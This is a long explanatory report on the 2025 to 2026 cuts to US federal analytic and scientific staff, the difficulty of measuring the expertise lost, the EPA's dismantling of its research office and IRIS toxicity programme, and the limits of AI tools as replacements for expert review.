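# Cuts to United States government policy and analytic staff, and the use of AI in their place

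## What do government analysts do, and how was the workforce cut in 2025?

In September 2024 the United States federal government employed about 2.3 million civilians, excluding the Postal Service. Sixteen months later it employed a little over 2 million. Most federal employees run programmes or deliver services, such as treating veterans, processing benefit claims and guarding borders. A smaller group, the analytic staff, produces or judges the evidence officials use to make decisions. It includes scientists, economists, statisticians, intelligence analysts and policy specialists. As the workforce shrank, agencies adopted artificial intelligence (AI) tools that draft, summarise and answer questions, and some officials said these would make up for lost staff. Whether the tools can do so depends on what work the analysts did.

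### One decision, from question to signature

The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), for example, limits fine particles in outdoor air, which are 2.5 micrometres or less across and lodge deep in the lungs. The Clean Air Act requires the agency to review this limit every five years and to set it at a level that protects public health with an adequate margin of safety. In February 2024 the EPA lowered the annual limit from 12 micrograms per cubic metre of air to 9.

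Staff first narrow the question to one they can answer, such as which illnesses a pollutant causes, after how long an exposure, and in which groups of people. Agency scientists then gather the published studies, which for fine particles run into the thousands, and grade how strongly they link the pollutant to each illness. Other staff estimate how many deaths would follow under a limit of 10, 9 or 8, and write a paper for the head of the agency on which limits the science could support. Economists estimate costs and benefits, although the Supreme Court held in 2001 that the EPA may not consider cost when it sets a limit of this kind. A federal advisory committee, here a panel of outside scientists, reviews the drafts and criticises them, and the White House budget office sends the proposal to other agencies for review. Companies, states and citizens submit comments, often with their own studies,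 and the agency must respond to the significant comments. Finally, the head of the agency, a political appointee, signs the rule.

Analysts produce the evidence summary, the estimates and the options paper. At nearly every stage they also judge other people's work, such as a contractor's model or a study that an industry group paid for. An agency has in-house judgment when it can tell whether an analysis is sound without relying on whoever supplied it. Analysts exercise that judgment daily through substantive review, which checks whether a draft's evidence and reasoning hold up, whereas proofreading checks only its wording.

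A simplified calculation with invented numbers shows what there is to check. Analysts commonly estimate the deaths that a tighter limit would avoid with a formula of this kind:

avoided deaths = D × (1 − e^(−β·Δx))

D is the yearly number of deaths before the change, Δx is the fall in pollution, and β is the strength of the link found in a health study. Suppose a region has 10,000 deaths a year and a limit lowers pollution by 1 microgram. If the analyst relies on a study in which death rates rise 6% for every 10 micrograms, β is about 0.0058 and the limit avoids about 58 deaths a year. If the study puts the rise at 12%, the limit avoids about 113. The arithmetic is correct in both cases, and the two memos would read equally well. It takes training to judge which study is more credible, because that depends on how each study measured exposure and whether it accounted for smoking and income.

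### The means of reduction

President Trump froze civilian hiring on his first day in office, 20 January 2025. The memorandum barred agencies from filling jobs that were vacant that day or creating new ones, according to *The State of the Science 1 Year On* in Eos, the magazine of the American Geophysical Union. Exceptions included immigration, national security and public safety. The freeze dismissed nobody, but it stopped agencies from replacing most people who left. The director of the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the government's human-resources agency, expected 317,000 departures in 2025. *Administration’s Radical Personnel Cuts Bypassed Congress and Lacked Transparency*, from the left-leaning Center on Budget and Policy Priorities, puts that at roughly 50% more than in an average year of Trump's first term. By that estimate, about two-thirds of the departures would have been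 ordinary turnover, which reduced the workforce because of the freeze.

More federal employees left through the deferred resignation program. Those who agreed to resign by 30 September 2025 stopped working but kept their pay and benefits until they left. The government-wide offer closed on 12 February, after two weeks, according to OPM's *Fork in the Road*, but several agencies later made their own offers.

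Agencies also dismissed probationary employees, who have been recently hired or promoted, usually within one or two years, and have weaker protection against dismissal. Removing them is quick, but it selects people by how new they are, which has little to do with how much an agency needs their jobs.

Executive Order 14210 of 11 February, *Implementing the President's "Department of Government Efficiency" Workforce Optimization Initiative* (Federal Register, 2025), went further by telling agency heads to prepare "large-scale reductions in force". A reduction in force is the legal procedure by which an agency abolishes positions and lays off the people in them, with rules on who goes first. The order gave priority to cutting offices whose functions no law requires. That probably exposed many research and evaluation units, which often exist because an agency chose to set them up. The order also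 called for a plan under which agencies would hire no more than one person for every four who left, and exempted public safety, immigration enforcement and law enforcement. In each agency, a representative of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the cost-cutting body that Elon Musk led, could object to filling a vacancy, and only the agency head could overrule them.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, collected figures from 22 of the 24 largest agencies. GAO's *Federal Agency Workforce Changes* (2026) counts nearly 378,000 departures in 2025 and about 127,000 hires. Of those who left, 83% retired or resigned, including about 129,000 through deferred resignation. Reductions in force account for 6,331 departures and dismissals during probation for 6,697, each under 2% of the total. CBPP gives a much higher figure for reductions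 in force, 17,000. The gap may be partly because GAO's count omits the foreign-aid agency USAID, which shrank from 4,895 people to 258.

Most people therefore left voluntarily, at least formally, though critics dispute how free the choice was. Eos quotes Russell Vought, the White House budget director, as wanting officials to be "traumatically affected". An agency that offers nearly everyone months of pay to leave, rather than choosing which positions to abolish, learns only afterwards which work and expertise it has lost. People close to a pension or with good prospects elsewhere have the most reason to accept. Hiring did little to make up for the losses where analysts work. Agencies as a whole hired about one person for every three who left, but the Department of Homeland Security replaced almost everyone, while the EPA replaced about one in ten.

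### The sequence, and the Supreme Court's ruling

- 20 January 2025: the hiring freeze begins.
- 28 January: OPM emails the deferred resignation offer to federal employees.
- 11 February: Trump signs Executive Order 14210. On 26 February the budget office and OPM tell agencies to submit plans for reductions in force and reorganisation.
- March: two district courts order about 20 agencies to take back dismissed probationary employees. Higher courts later suspend both orders.
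- 22 May: Judge Susan Illston in San Francisco blocks large reductions in force at about 20 agencies. A president may not begin such a reorganisation "without partnering with Congress", she writes, in words that the ABA Journal quotes. An appeals court upholds her order on 30 May, as Eos' *Supreme Court Lets Trump Proceed with Mass Firings* reports.
- 8 July: the Supreme Court lifts the block.
- September: a district court rules that OPM had no authority to direct other agencies to dismiss their probationary staff. The government appeals. At the end of the month most deferred resignations fall due.
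- 1 October to 12 November: the government shuts down for want of a budget, and agencies issue about 4,000 layoff notices. A judge halts them on 15 October. Congress then voids them and bars further reductions in force until 30 January 2026.

In *Trump v. American Federation of Government Employees* (July 2025), the U.S. Supreme Court majority found that the government would probably succeed in showing that the executive order and the memorandum of 26 February were lawful, but it expressed no view on any agency's actual plan. Justice Sotomayor joined the majority because the order directed agencies to stay within the law and the plans themselves were not before the Court.

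Justice Jackson, the only dissenter, thought the case depended on a question of fact. Nobody claimed that a president may restructure the government alone. The government said it was only trimming staff under powers it already had, while the unions, nonprofits and local governments that sued said it was dismantling agencies. Judge Illston had sided with the plaintiffs based on 68 sworn declarations from them and one from the government, and Jackson saw no reason for a higher court to disregard Illston's findings. She also cited President Clinton, who in 1993 ordered a 4% staff cut over three years through attrition and early departures, and later obtained a statute for it.

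The ruling affected headcount less than the attention it drew would suggest, because so few people left through a reduction in force. But it did remove the main legal obstacle to these layoffs, and the prospect of being laid off may have led others to resign.

### The overall scale

Federal civilian employment fell 12%, from 2,313,216 in September 2024 to 2,035,344 in January 2026, according to *The Federal Workforce One Year into the Trump Administration*, an analysis of OPM data by the nonprofit Partnership for Public Service. Eos reports a smaller fall of 9.9%, to 2,084,618 in January 2026, but that count is probably from an earlier month, because the data OPM released that January ran only to November 2025. At the 22 agencies that GAO covered, employment fell 11.3% between December 2024 and January 2026. The Partnership's total leaves out much of the intelligence community, so it can't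 be used to work out how many intelligence analysts left.

The total seems to have changed little during 2026. OPM's *Workforce Changes* reports a net workforce loss of 258,108 from 20 January 2025 as of September 2026, with some Defense Department data missing. Such figures may become harder for outsiders to check, because in December 2026 OPM disabled public access to two dashboards of workforce data while it reviewed what they made available (Heckman, 2026, *OPM pulls federal workforce data from website to assess ‘extent’ of information*).

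### The case for the cuts and the main objection

The administration's first reason for the cuts was cost. Vought and Ezell (2025) wrote in their memorandum of 26 February, *Guidance on Agency RIF and Reorganization Plans*, that the federal government is "costly, inefficient, and deeply in debt" and spends tax money on programmes that benefit "radical interest groups". A second reason was duplication. Executive Order 14210 required each agency head to report whether the agency or any of its parts "should be eliminated or consolidated".

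In these documents, the complaint of political bias among staff is mostly a complaint about accountability. The order promised to end "insularity". OPM's *Deferred Resignation Email to Federal Employees* (2025), which contained the resignation offer, listed restored accountability for employees with "policy-making authority" among the president's first acts. The underlying argument, which is a serious one, is that career staff who choose which evidence reaches an elected president can frustrate the voters' choice without anyone noticing. However, the order cites no instance of slanted analysis, and most departures came through methods that did not select people by the quality or slant of their work.

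Supporters also argue that the country managed without the lost staff. Times Leader's *It can be done*, a newspaper editorial, asks whether readers noticed the reduction, supposes they didn't, and infers "major inefficiencies". This is a fair reply to anyone who predicted general collapse, but it is weaker for analytic work, where a mistake in a pollution limit or a forecast may take years to be noticed.

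CBPP's main objection is that the cuts were "unaccompanied by any clear plan on how to maintain the programs and services" that Congress continued to fund. CBPP is an advocacy group, but its best evidence is the administration's own budget. The president proposed to cut about 140,000 jobs in 2026, but some 220,000 had already gone by November 2025. The losses were also distributed differently from the proposal. The Commerce Department shrank by 14% when it was supposed to grow by 1%, and NASA had lost 6% of its staff rather than the proposed 31%. It is hard to see these cuts as carrying out a plan. Agencies wrote reorganisation plans, but the government refused to disclose nearly all of them in the litigation, so outsiders could not tell whether they provided for the work that remained.

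### What a language model adds, and what it leaves undone

A large language model, the technology behind current chatbots, is an AI system trained on a huge body of text. Training adjusts billions of internal numbers until the model is good at predicting the next word fragment, and further training steers it towards answers that people rate as helpful. To write, the model computes a probability for every possible next fragment, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. No step in that loop checks whether a statement is true. The likely continuation is usually correct when the training text covers a subject thoroughly, but when coverage is thin the model can still produce something that looks right, such as a reference to a nonexistent article with plausible authors and a real journal. Such fabrication is often called hallucination. Developers reduce it by connecting models to search engines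 and document collections, but a model can also misreport what it retrieves. Polished prose from a human analyst was at least weak evidence that somebody had read the studies. A fluent draft from a model is not evidence of sound analysis, because the model will write equally polished prose for the 58 deaths and for the 113.

Designers can avoid using a model for the part of a task it does badly. MeriTalk's *OPM Launches AI Chatbot for Federal Workforce Data* describes a chatbot that OPM launched in October 2026. The model only translates a question into a database query. The figures come from OPM's records, and the user can see the query and check it. This works for counting, where the answer is already in a table. But an agency still needs someone who knows the subject to judge which of two health studies to believe, because no table holds that answer. It also needs people who understand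 the tools, and GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that some of them have left too. Officials in the tax agency's research and statistics unit told GAO they had lost 63 employees who worked on AI full-time or part-time.

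## How much expertise left, and how well can it be measured?

In January 2026, the journal Science analysed OPM's personnel records and found that 10,109 employees with doctorates in science, technology, engineering, mathematics or health left the government in 2025, a figure that has been widely repeated. FlowingData's *10k fewer STEM PhDs employed by the federal government* (2026) gives this as 14% of all such employees, which implies a total of about 72,000 at the end of 2024. Most of those who left quit or retired. The advocacy group Stand Up For Science (2026) reported in a press release that departures outnumbered hires by 11 to 1 at 14 agencies, for a net loss of 4,224 employees with doctorates.

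Some reports misstated these numbers. FlowingData wrote that the group "shrank by 10,109", but that figure counts departures without subtracting hires. *U.S. Government Loses Over 10,000 STEM Ph.D. Holders in Historic Exodus* gave the 14% as a share of the whole federal workforce, which would mean more than 300,000 doctorates. The ratio of 11 to 1 covers fewer than half of the departures. If 11 people left for each one hired, and the net loss was 4,224, then about 4,650 left and about 420 joined. The other 5,500 or so who left worked at agencies the ratio doesn't cover.

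### Did experts leave at a higher rate than everyone else?

Federal employees with doctorates left in 2025 at about the same rate as the workforce as a whole. Science put all federal departures that year at 335,192, about 14.5% of the September 2024 workforce. Doctorate holders left at a rate of 14%, and they made up about 3% of both the workforce and the departures. Pew Research Center's *Federal workforce shrank 10% in Trump’s first year back in office*, a separate analysis of OPM data, also finds few noteworthy differences in departures by level of education.

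Doctorate holders left at a much higher rate in 2025 than before. In the first eleven months of 2024, 4,576 left, and the 2025 figure was 2.2 times as high. Departures across the whole workforce rose by a factor of 1.8, by Pew's count. Before 2025, doctorate holders seem to have been slightly less likely to leave than other employees, and that difference has mostly disappeared.

Science also calculated that the doctorate holders who left in 2025 had 106,636 years of federal service in total, or about 10.5 years each. The average for those who left in 2024 was 10.6 years. So the people who left in 2025 were about as experienced, on average, as those who leave in an ordinary year, but the government lost more than twice as many of them.

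The clearer difference is in hiring. Across the government, 335,192 people left and agencies hired about one person for every three departures, which implies about 112,000 hires and a net loss of 9.7% of the workforce. If agencies had replaced doctorate holders at the same rate, they would have hired about 3,400 and ended with 9% fewer. If every agency had hired only one for every 11 who left, they would have hired about 900 and ended with 13% fewer. The true loss is probably in between, at about 11% if the agencies outside Science's 14 hired at the government-wide rate. Akram (2026), in *The biggest story in the federal workforce cuts isn't how many left*, a commentary in Government Executive, similarly argues that in the cuts as a whole, the people whom agencies did not replace matter more than the number who left.

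It is less clear that agencies chose to do without doctorates in particular. GAO's figures for employees of every kind, from January 2025 to early January 2026, show similar ratios at several research agencies:

| Agency | Left | Hired | Departures per hire |
|---|---|---|---|
| National Science Foundation | 621 | 41 | 15 |
| NASA | 4,646 | 412 | 11 |
| Environmental Protection Agency | 4,463 | 429 | 10 |
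| Department of Energy | 5,038 | 512 | 10 |
| Health and Human Services | 21,438 | 2,884 | 7 |
| Department of Commerce | 10,591 | 3,698 | 3 |
| Homeland Security | 27,934 | 25,728 | 1.1 |
| All 22 agencies | 377,722 | 127,360 | 3 |

Counting staff in all occupations, NASA hired one person for every 11 who left. Doctorate holders may therefore have gone unreplaced mainly because they worked at agencies that replaced hardly anyone, but the effect on an agency's in-house judgment is the same whatever the reason.

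These comparisons are approximate because the counts cover different periods. Science's count of doctorates appears to stop on 30 November 2025, Pew's covers the calendar year, and GAO's runs to 10 January 2026. GAO also counts people who transferred to another agency, most of whom Pew leaves out.

### Late departures

Moving the end date of a count by a few weeks can change the measured loss considerably. OPM's monthly headcount includes everyone an agency still formally employs, and people who took deferred resignations stayed on the payroll until 30 September, or until the end of December if they were close to retirement. An office could therefore lose its analyst months before the records showed it. GAO counted about 134,000 departures from the largest agencies in the first half of 2025, and roughly 144,000 more people had approval to leave but had not yet gone. Partnership for Public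 Service's *Latest FedScope data offers a glimpse into federal workforce changes under DOGE* notes that almost the entire staff of USAID, then on leave and awaiting removal, still counted as active.

NASA is the most striking example of how much the estimates depend on the dates they cover. *Federal Science Workforce Declines Sharply Under Trump* (Zhang, 2026) put the agency's staff loss at 12%, using data to December. The figure rose to 24% when OPM added January, and 95% of the additional departures were deferred resignations. Pew had found a fall of only 6.3% from one December to the next, while GAO's figure for 10 January is 20.7%. CBPP had argued that the cuts followed no plan, partly because NASA had lost 6% of its staff when the president had proposed 31%. The January figures weaken that argument because they are much closer to the proposal.

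Science's figure of 10,109 is probably too low, because OPM's January release did not yet include everyone who had taken a deferred resignation, as MeriTalk reported at the time.

### Two totals for science agencies

The Partnership for Public Service keeps a running total of staff losses at what it calls science agencies. Its *The Unraveling of Public Science* puts the loss at 94,999, or 11.9% of staff, between September 2024 and December 2025. Bogardus (2026), in *Cuts trigger scientific brain drain as Trump reshapes government*, reports a total of more than 117,000 from an edition dated 2 June 2026. Federal News Network's *Federal science agencies facing a ‘generational loss,’ nonprofit says* (2026) gives close to 118,000 through February 2026.

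Two more months of departures explain part of the gap, but the Partnership also seems to have changed which employees it counts. If 94,999 people were 11.9% of the staff, these agencies began with about 798,000 employees and had about 703,000 left in December. Yet the June edition lists 726,000 still employed in February, even though the agencies were shrinking. Its starting figure must have been about 844,000. Subtracting one total from the other therefore doesn't show how many people left in early 2026.

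Both totals count everyone who works at an agency on the Partnership's list, not just scientists. Government Executive's *Nearly 95k science employees left government as Trump downsized agency workforces* (2026) gets this wrong in its headline. The list includes the veterans' hospital system, the National Park Service, the Farm Service Agency and the Federal Emergency Management Agency, so the totals include nurses and park rangers as well as chemists. The biomedical group, which contains the veterans' hospitals, had about 495,000 staff, over 60% of the total, and lost 7.3% of them. The group closest to what most people would call science agencies, which includes NASA, the National Science Foundation and the Department of Energy, lost 6,037 people, or 13.3%, before NASA's January departures.

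A definition this broad can make a proportionate loss look targeted. Science agencies employed about 35% of the federal workforce to begin with, so Government Executive's report that more than a third of recently laid-off civil servants worked at one does not by itself show that science was singled out. In the June edition, these agencies accounted for roughly 40% of all staff losses, somewhat more than their share of the workforce, which was about 36% by that edition's count.

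### Length of service

GAO's *Recent Federal Workforce Changes at OPM* (2026) reports that OPM's headcount fell by 1,052, or 35%, between December 2024 and March 2026. Of the 1,235 people who left, 57% had at least 11 years of federal service and 18% had at least 31. GAO calls this "a significant loss of institutional knowledge".

That is plausible, but GAO does not say what share of OPM's staff had 11 years of service before the cuts. If it was also 57%, experienced people left at the same rate as everyone else. The figures on age are more informative. The number of staff aged 60 or over fell by 49%, compared with 35% for the agency as a whole. Of those under 30, 41% left, about the same share as among all OPM staff. GAO had identified skills gaps at the agency before 2025 and now sees a risk that the departures will make them worse.

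There is a case for the cuts at OPM. The agency had grown by 17% between 2019 and 2024, so its staff in March 2026 was 23% below the 2019 level, a smaller fall than 35%. HR Dive reported that OPM's director, Scott Kupor, presented the cuts as part of an effort to improve the government's finances. But OPM gave GAO no documents, declined to meet and did not answer written questions, although it did comment on a draft. GAO therefore could not say why OPM had closed particular offices or how much it expected to save.

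Government-wide data on length of service are easy to misread as showing that the cuts fell mainly on beginners and spared experts. Pew reports that employees with less than two years' experience fell from 16.2% of the workforce to 10.3% during 2025, a drop of about 161,000 people out of a net loss of nearly 238,000. Agencies did dismiss some probationary employees, but a hiring freeze would have a similar effect even without dismissals, because people pass the two-year mark and few newcomers replace them. Federal News Network reports that the number of career senior executives has fallen by nearly 30%.

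### The Pentagon's missing assessment

The Defense Department's civilian workforce fell by 9.9% during 2025, from 793,155 to 714,780, according to GAO's *Civilian Workforce* (2026). The law requires the secretary of defense to analyse the effects on seven things, including workload, readiness and cost, before reducing planned civilian staffing. GAO interviewed officials from 12 parts of the department and found that most had done some analysis, largely to justify exempting particular jobs. However, their work on deferred resignations may not have covered everything the law requires, and the department had no plan to study the cuts' effects afterwards. It has accepted GAO's recommendation to make one. Noury's report in Military Times that the Pentagon had failed to evaluate the effects of the cuts is slightly broader than GAO's finding.

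The quality of the analysis varied a lot. U.S. Space Command wrote a justification for each of 23 people or posts it wanted to keep, covering their unique skills and institutional knowledge, among other things. Elsewhere, speed hindered the analysis. Employees accepted the first offer by replying to an email with the word "Resign", and officials suspected that the lists of applicants included people who had sent only questions or out-of-office messages. About 550 Army employees said they had never applied. Officials from the Navy and the Air Force, among others, said they had to abolish a position for every application, even those they had rejected.

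The hiring freeze could affect in-house judgment at the Defense Contract Audit Agency, whose auditors check what military contractors charge. The Defense Department gave the auditors no general exemption, although the agency asked repeatedly for one between March and August 2025. In August, the agency warned of financial losses if audits were disrupted.

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said the cuts would make the government "more efficient and responsive". Officials told GAO of some early benefits, such as better organisation, but also of strained capacity. Without an assessment, neither Hegseth nor his critics can show whether the benefits outweighed the strain.

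### Employees missing from public data

Intelligence analysts are the largest gap in OPM's figures for this subject. OPM's *Data Sources* (2026) lists the employers that the figures leave out, including the Central Intelligence Agency, the National Security Agency, the Defense Intelligence Agency, the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. The figures also leave out State Department diplomats in the Foreign Service and the uniformed officers of the Public Health Service.

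OPM has also withheld many details about the employees it does count. Pew found that nearly half of the records for December 2025 give no job location or pay. At the Department of Energy, Zhang found that the number of physical-science employees with less than a year's service appears to have dropped from 116 to 12. But OPM had redacted the length of service of more than 200 others, so the real number could be much higher than 12. According to the Partnership, OPM also changed how it classifies dismissals for misconduct and poor performance, which may make it harder to see who was pushed out.

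However, OPM publishes more data, and more often, than it did before 2026. OPM's *Data Downloads* (2026) offers individual records without names as of September 2026. A researcher could use them to repeat Science's analysis with the late resignations included.

### A better measure of lost judgment

Even complete records would measure judgment only indirectly. A count of science and health doctorates leaves out a statistician with a master's degree or an intelligence analyst who studied history, and may include a psychologist who only treats patients. A total of years of federal service is the same for one person with 30 years as for ten people with three, and it omits the earlier experience of a scientist who arrives from a university at 50. Job categories are broad. Zhang reports that science agencies lost the most people in administration and in "program management and analysis", a label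 that could cover someone who judges research proposals and someone who tracks spending.

The larger problem is that averages don't show which subjects lost their specialists. An agency can check an analysis only if it still employs somebody who knows the subject. If each subject has k specialists, and each specialist has a probability p of leaving independently of the others, the expected share of subjects left with nobody is p^k. With p at 14%, that share is 14% for an agency with one specialist per subject, 2% with two and 0.3% with three. At the National Science Foundation, where departures in 2025 came to 43% of average staff, the corresponding shares would be 43%, 18% and 8%. In practice, colleagues don't leave independently, since the same offer appeals to several people close to a pension, so losses would be worse than this in subjects with more than one specialist.

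The National Institute of Standards and Technology dismissed a group of physicists who measured the properties of atoms. Makers of microchips and medical devices depend on their results. NASA took the team on as contractors, but according to the Partnership, it will probably take more than a year and a half to get their experiments running again. OPM's data would show a handful of departures and no matching hires, because it doesn't include contractors. It wouldn't show that the physicists were still working for the government, or how long their work had stopped.

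Replacement figures also don't measure whether new employees can do what their predecessors did. The Partnership estimated that agencies had refilled the posts of 20,600 people who took deferred resignations (Newhouse, 2026, *Agencies backfilled 20,600 employees who left government under the deferred resignation programs*). OPM disputed the analysis and argued that it also showed that about 85% of the people who left had not been replaced.

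For a good measure of the remaining expertise, each agency would list the subjects on which it has to judge evidence, and record how many of its staff could do a substantive review in each before the cuts and how many can now. The count would include new hires and returning experts, and would cover the intelligence agencies, even if only as totals. An even better measure would also test reviewers directly, by giving them drafts that contain known errors and recording how many they find.

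It is too late to establish what skills staff at most agencies had before 2025. OPM is a partial exception, because an assessment it sponsored in March 2022 found skills gaps serious enough to threaten its strategic plan. Repeating that assessment would give at least one comparison of skills before and after the cuts. GAO recommended in 2023 that OPM draw up a plan to close the gaps. OPM has not done so, and its officials say they are prioritizing workforce changes.

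## What did closing the EPA's research office remove?

Between May 2025 and March 2026, the EPA dismantled its Office of Research and Development, which did most of the agency's own science. Most of the office's staff moved to other jobs at the EPA, but several hundred left. The agency also ended the central programme that had assessed the toxicity of chemicals for four decades. The end of that programme may matter more for the EPA's in-house judgment than the departures.

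### Why research stood apart

The office dated from the EPA's founding in 1970. Its staff measured and modelled pollutants, assessed their effects on health and tested ways to clean them up, according to the Congressional Research Service's *EPA’s Proposed Reorganization of Its Office of Research and Development* (2025). It also supplied models and monitoring tools to the rest of the agency. Chet Wayland, a retired head of air quality monitoring at the EPA, argues in Scientific American's *How Gutting the EPA's Research Team Could Impact Clean Air* that the full effect of losing the office may appear only when the current tools become obsolete.

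The EPA's programme offices, which write its rules, each cover one field, such as air, water or chemicals, and much of their work has legal deadlines. A 1981 law required the agency to run a separate programme of long-term research and to spend 15% of its research money on such work, according to the House Science Committee's hearing briefing *Advancing Environmental Protection Through Science and Technology* (2026). The EPA also wanted the scientists who judged toxicity to be independent of the offices that would use their results. Its website called their placement in the research office "intentional", as quoted in the Union of Concerned Scientists' *EPA Leadership Strip the Agency of Its Ability to Protect Us*.

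This separation had drawbacks. The committee's paper cites reports in which GAO and the National Academies of Sciences raised concerns, including that the office was isolated from the agency's scientific needs.

### One chemical, from literature search to regulation

The toxicity programme was the Integrated Risk Information System (IRIS), which began in 1985 and produced more than 500 assessments. One of the most disputed covers ethylene oxide, a gas used to sterilise medical equipment.

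IRIS scientists began with a largely routine search for studies of a chemical in people, animals and cells, then judged how reliable each study was. For ethylene oxide, the main human evidence came from workers at sterilising plants, so the scientists had to assess how well researchers had estimated how much of the gas those workers had breathed years earlier. They then decided whether the studies together showed that the gas causes cancer.

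Next they worked out how the risk rises with the dose. The workers had inhaled far more of the gas than people who live near a plant, so the scientists had to extend a curve from high doses to low ones, where there is little data. Several curves can fit the workers' records about equally well and still give very different risks for the neighbours. The scientists also chose a cautious upper limit over a best estimate. In 2016 they concluded that ethylene oxide was a more potent carcinogen than the agency had believed. On 27 April 2026 the EPA's deputy administrator ended the programme with a memo, *Future Development and Use of Risk Assessments*, which said that the choice of curve and the upper limit had made their value up to five times too strict (Fotouhi, 2026).

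For effects other than cancer, a common method starts from a dose that did no harm in an animal study and divides it by uncertainty factors:

safe daily dose = D / (A × H × G)

D is the animal dose. The factor A allows for differences between animals and humans, H for people who are more sensitive than most, and G for gaps in the data. If D is 10 milligrams per kilogram of body weight and each factor is 10, dividing D by all three gives a safe dose of 0.01 milligrams per kilogram. If each factor is 3, the safe dose is about 0.37, or 37 times as high, although no single choice looks extreme.

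Fotouhi objects to stacking cautious steps in this way, and he is right that their effects multiply. He also repeats a criticism that the value for ethylene oxide was at least 10,000 times lower than natural levels in the human body. This is a weaker argument, because the value concerns the extra risk from added exposure, and the gas the body makes may itself cause some cancers.

Other EPA offices, other agencies, the public and outside scientists reviewed each draft and could challenge any of these choices. This took time, and the procedure the EPA adopted in 2009 had 13 steps. The agency then posted the final number, and a programme office combined it with its own estimate of exposure. For a carcinogen in air:

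extra lifetime risk = unit risk × concentration

The unit risk is the IRIS number, and the concentration is what people near a plant breathe. The EPA's air office generally accepts an extra risk of up to about 1 in 10,000. If the formula gives 3 in 10,000 for the plant's closest neighbours, a unit risk five times lower would give 0.6 in 10,000. So the curve a scientist in another office chose years earlier can determine whether a plant needs new equipment.

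### From planned layoffs to resignations

In March 2025 the press reported a plan to dissolve the office and cut up to 75% of its staff. This meant up to 1,155 people out of 1,540 positions, according to agency documents that Democratic staff of the House science committee had reviewed (Daly, 2025, *EPA eliminates research and development office as it begins thousands of layoffs*). On 2 May the EPA's administrator, Lee Zeldin, announced that scientists would move into the programme offices and a new Office of Applied Science and Environmental Solutions within his own office. On 18 July, ten days after the Supreme Court lifted the block on large layoffs, the EPA said it would eliminate the research office and begin a reduction in force there.

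The EPA denies those layoffs, saying in *FACT CHECK* (2026), a rebuttal of a New York Times article, that no one in the office has been laid off in the reorganisation. The agency instead made repeated resignation offers and aimed the last one, in September, at research staff, according to E&E News' *2,500+ EPA employees take Trump’s resignation offer*. The new science office opened on 19 October. On 13 February 2026 the EPA notified Congress that it was closing the old one, and in April it sent reassignment notices to the last 124 employees.

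Accounts differ on how voluntary these departures were. Betsy Southerland, a former head of science in the EPA's water office, says in Inside Climate News' *EPA Hits 40-Year Lows in Staffing* that research staff "were forced out". She says the agency told them it was eliminating their office and they could look for a vacancy elsewhere or retire.

### Reconciling the staff counts

Reports put the research office's staff at between 1,500 and 1,900. The higher number, from the Congressional Research Service, is how many full-time employees the 2025 budget request was expected to support. Another count, of 1,540 positions, leaves out public health officers and special government employees, who are usually temporary advisers. *EPA announces layoffs* (Borst and Bogardus, 2025) gives a figure consistent with that count, "roughly 1,500" staff.

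Of these people, 456 took deferred resignation, according to *Where the ‘Fork’ took a bite out of EPA* (Bogardus, 2026). The new science office has about 500 staff, which leaves nearly 600 people who moved to programme offices or left by another route. This estimate is rough because some of the new office's staff probably came from elsewhere in the agency.

About 30% of the research office's staff accepted the resignation offer, almost twice the rate for the EPA as a whole. The Society of Environmental Journalists' *2,500+ EPA Employees Take Trump's Resignation Offer* gives about 2,620 acceptances across the agency, or 16% of its staff in January 2025.

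The EPA's and OPM's figures for the agency's total staff seem to start from different totals. The EPA said it had 16,155 employees in January 2025 and would shrink to 12,448, a cut of 23%. Inside Climate News, using OPM data, found 12,849 employees at the end of January 2026 and a fall of 24%, which implies a starting total of about 16,900. From the EPA's starting total, the fall would be 20%. GAO's count of departures and hires gives a net loss of 4,034, which fits the OPM figures better.

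The agency lost proportionately more employees with doctorates and in health occupations, and more than half of its team leaders left. Almost 2,000 people left at the end of December alone. Their median length of service was 30.3 years, compared with 10.8 for the staff who remain. Many were retiring, so the figure probably overstates the experience of all those who left during the year. Still, the agency lost a large share of its most experienced people almost at once. Those who left in 2025 included members of a team that had developed a faster way to evaluate the health risks of PFAS, the long-lasting industrial compounds often called forever chemicals. Southerland doubts that new recruits could take over the work, because the method's developers are no longer there to train them.

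### The case for moving the scientists, and the objection

The EPA credits its reorganisation with savings of $748.8 million. Closing the research office can't account for all of that, because Congress gave the agency's research programmes only $501.4 million in 2025.

A better argument for putting scientists closer to rulemaking comes from Fotouhi, who points out that toxicity assessments contain policy choices, such as which group of people to protect and which response counts as harm. The right choice can depend on the law, so he wants the office that applies the law to make it. Programme offices already did their own assessments for pesticides and many industrial chemicals. They also spent extra time reconciling IRIS values with their legal requirements, which he says sometimes delayed protective rules. An EPA spokesperson told Inside Climate News that the agency had inherited hundreds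 of overdue reviews of new chemicals and more than 12,000 overdue reviews of pesticides.

The objection is that a programme office has a stake in the result. Its leaders may want a rule that survives a lawsuit or pleases the administrator, and outsiders are less likely to notice a changed uncertainty factor than a changed rule. This pressure could favour industry or, under a different administration, push the values towards more caution than the evidence supports.

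Critics of the memo also point to its author's former client. ProPublica reports that Fotouhi used to represent Medline, which uses ethylene oxide. The EPA says he has complied with all applicable ethics obligations.

The new science office is under explicit political control. A memo requires its work to be "supported by appropriate political leadership", according to *EPA sets ‘no surprises’ science policy, reassigns researchers* (Bogardus and Borst, 2026). Maureen Gwinn, the career scientist who wrote the memo, told Congress that she wrote it after discussions about aligning research with the administration's priorities. She also acknowledged some delays to research that touched on executive orders, according to Nextgov's *EPA’s research efforts are swayed by administration priorities, official says* (2026).

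The EPA replies that a political appointee also led the old office under President Biden. Chris Frey, who led it then, says the difference is that projects now depend mainly on political approval. Control over publication may have changed less. Jennifer Orme-Zavaleta, a former senior official in the office, told Bogardus and Borst that the new clearance rules were not very different from the old ones.

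The separate research office could shield scientists while they assessed a chemical, but it could not make political leaders release the results. IRIS scientists finished a report on PFNA, one of the forever chemicals, in April 2025, while the office still existed. A year later the administration was still refusing to publish it, ProPublica reports.

### Who assesses toxicity in late 2026

The programme offices now assess toxicity, and the new science office coordinates the work. The old IRIS values are still online, but EPA's *Integrated Risk Information System* page warns that they are "not necessarily intended for use as regulatory levels". Fotouhi told programme offices to review past decisions that relied on them and encouraged outside users to do the same. His memo created no replacement values, as the law firm Holland & Knight (2026) notes. States that rely on IRIS values therefore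 have to defend figures that the EPA has questioned or find others.

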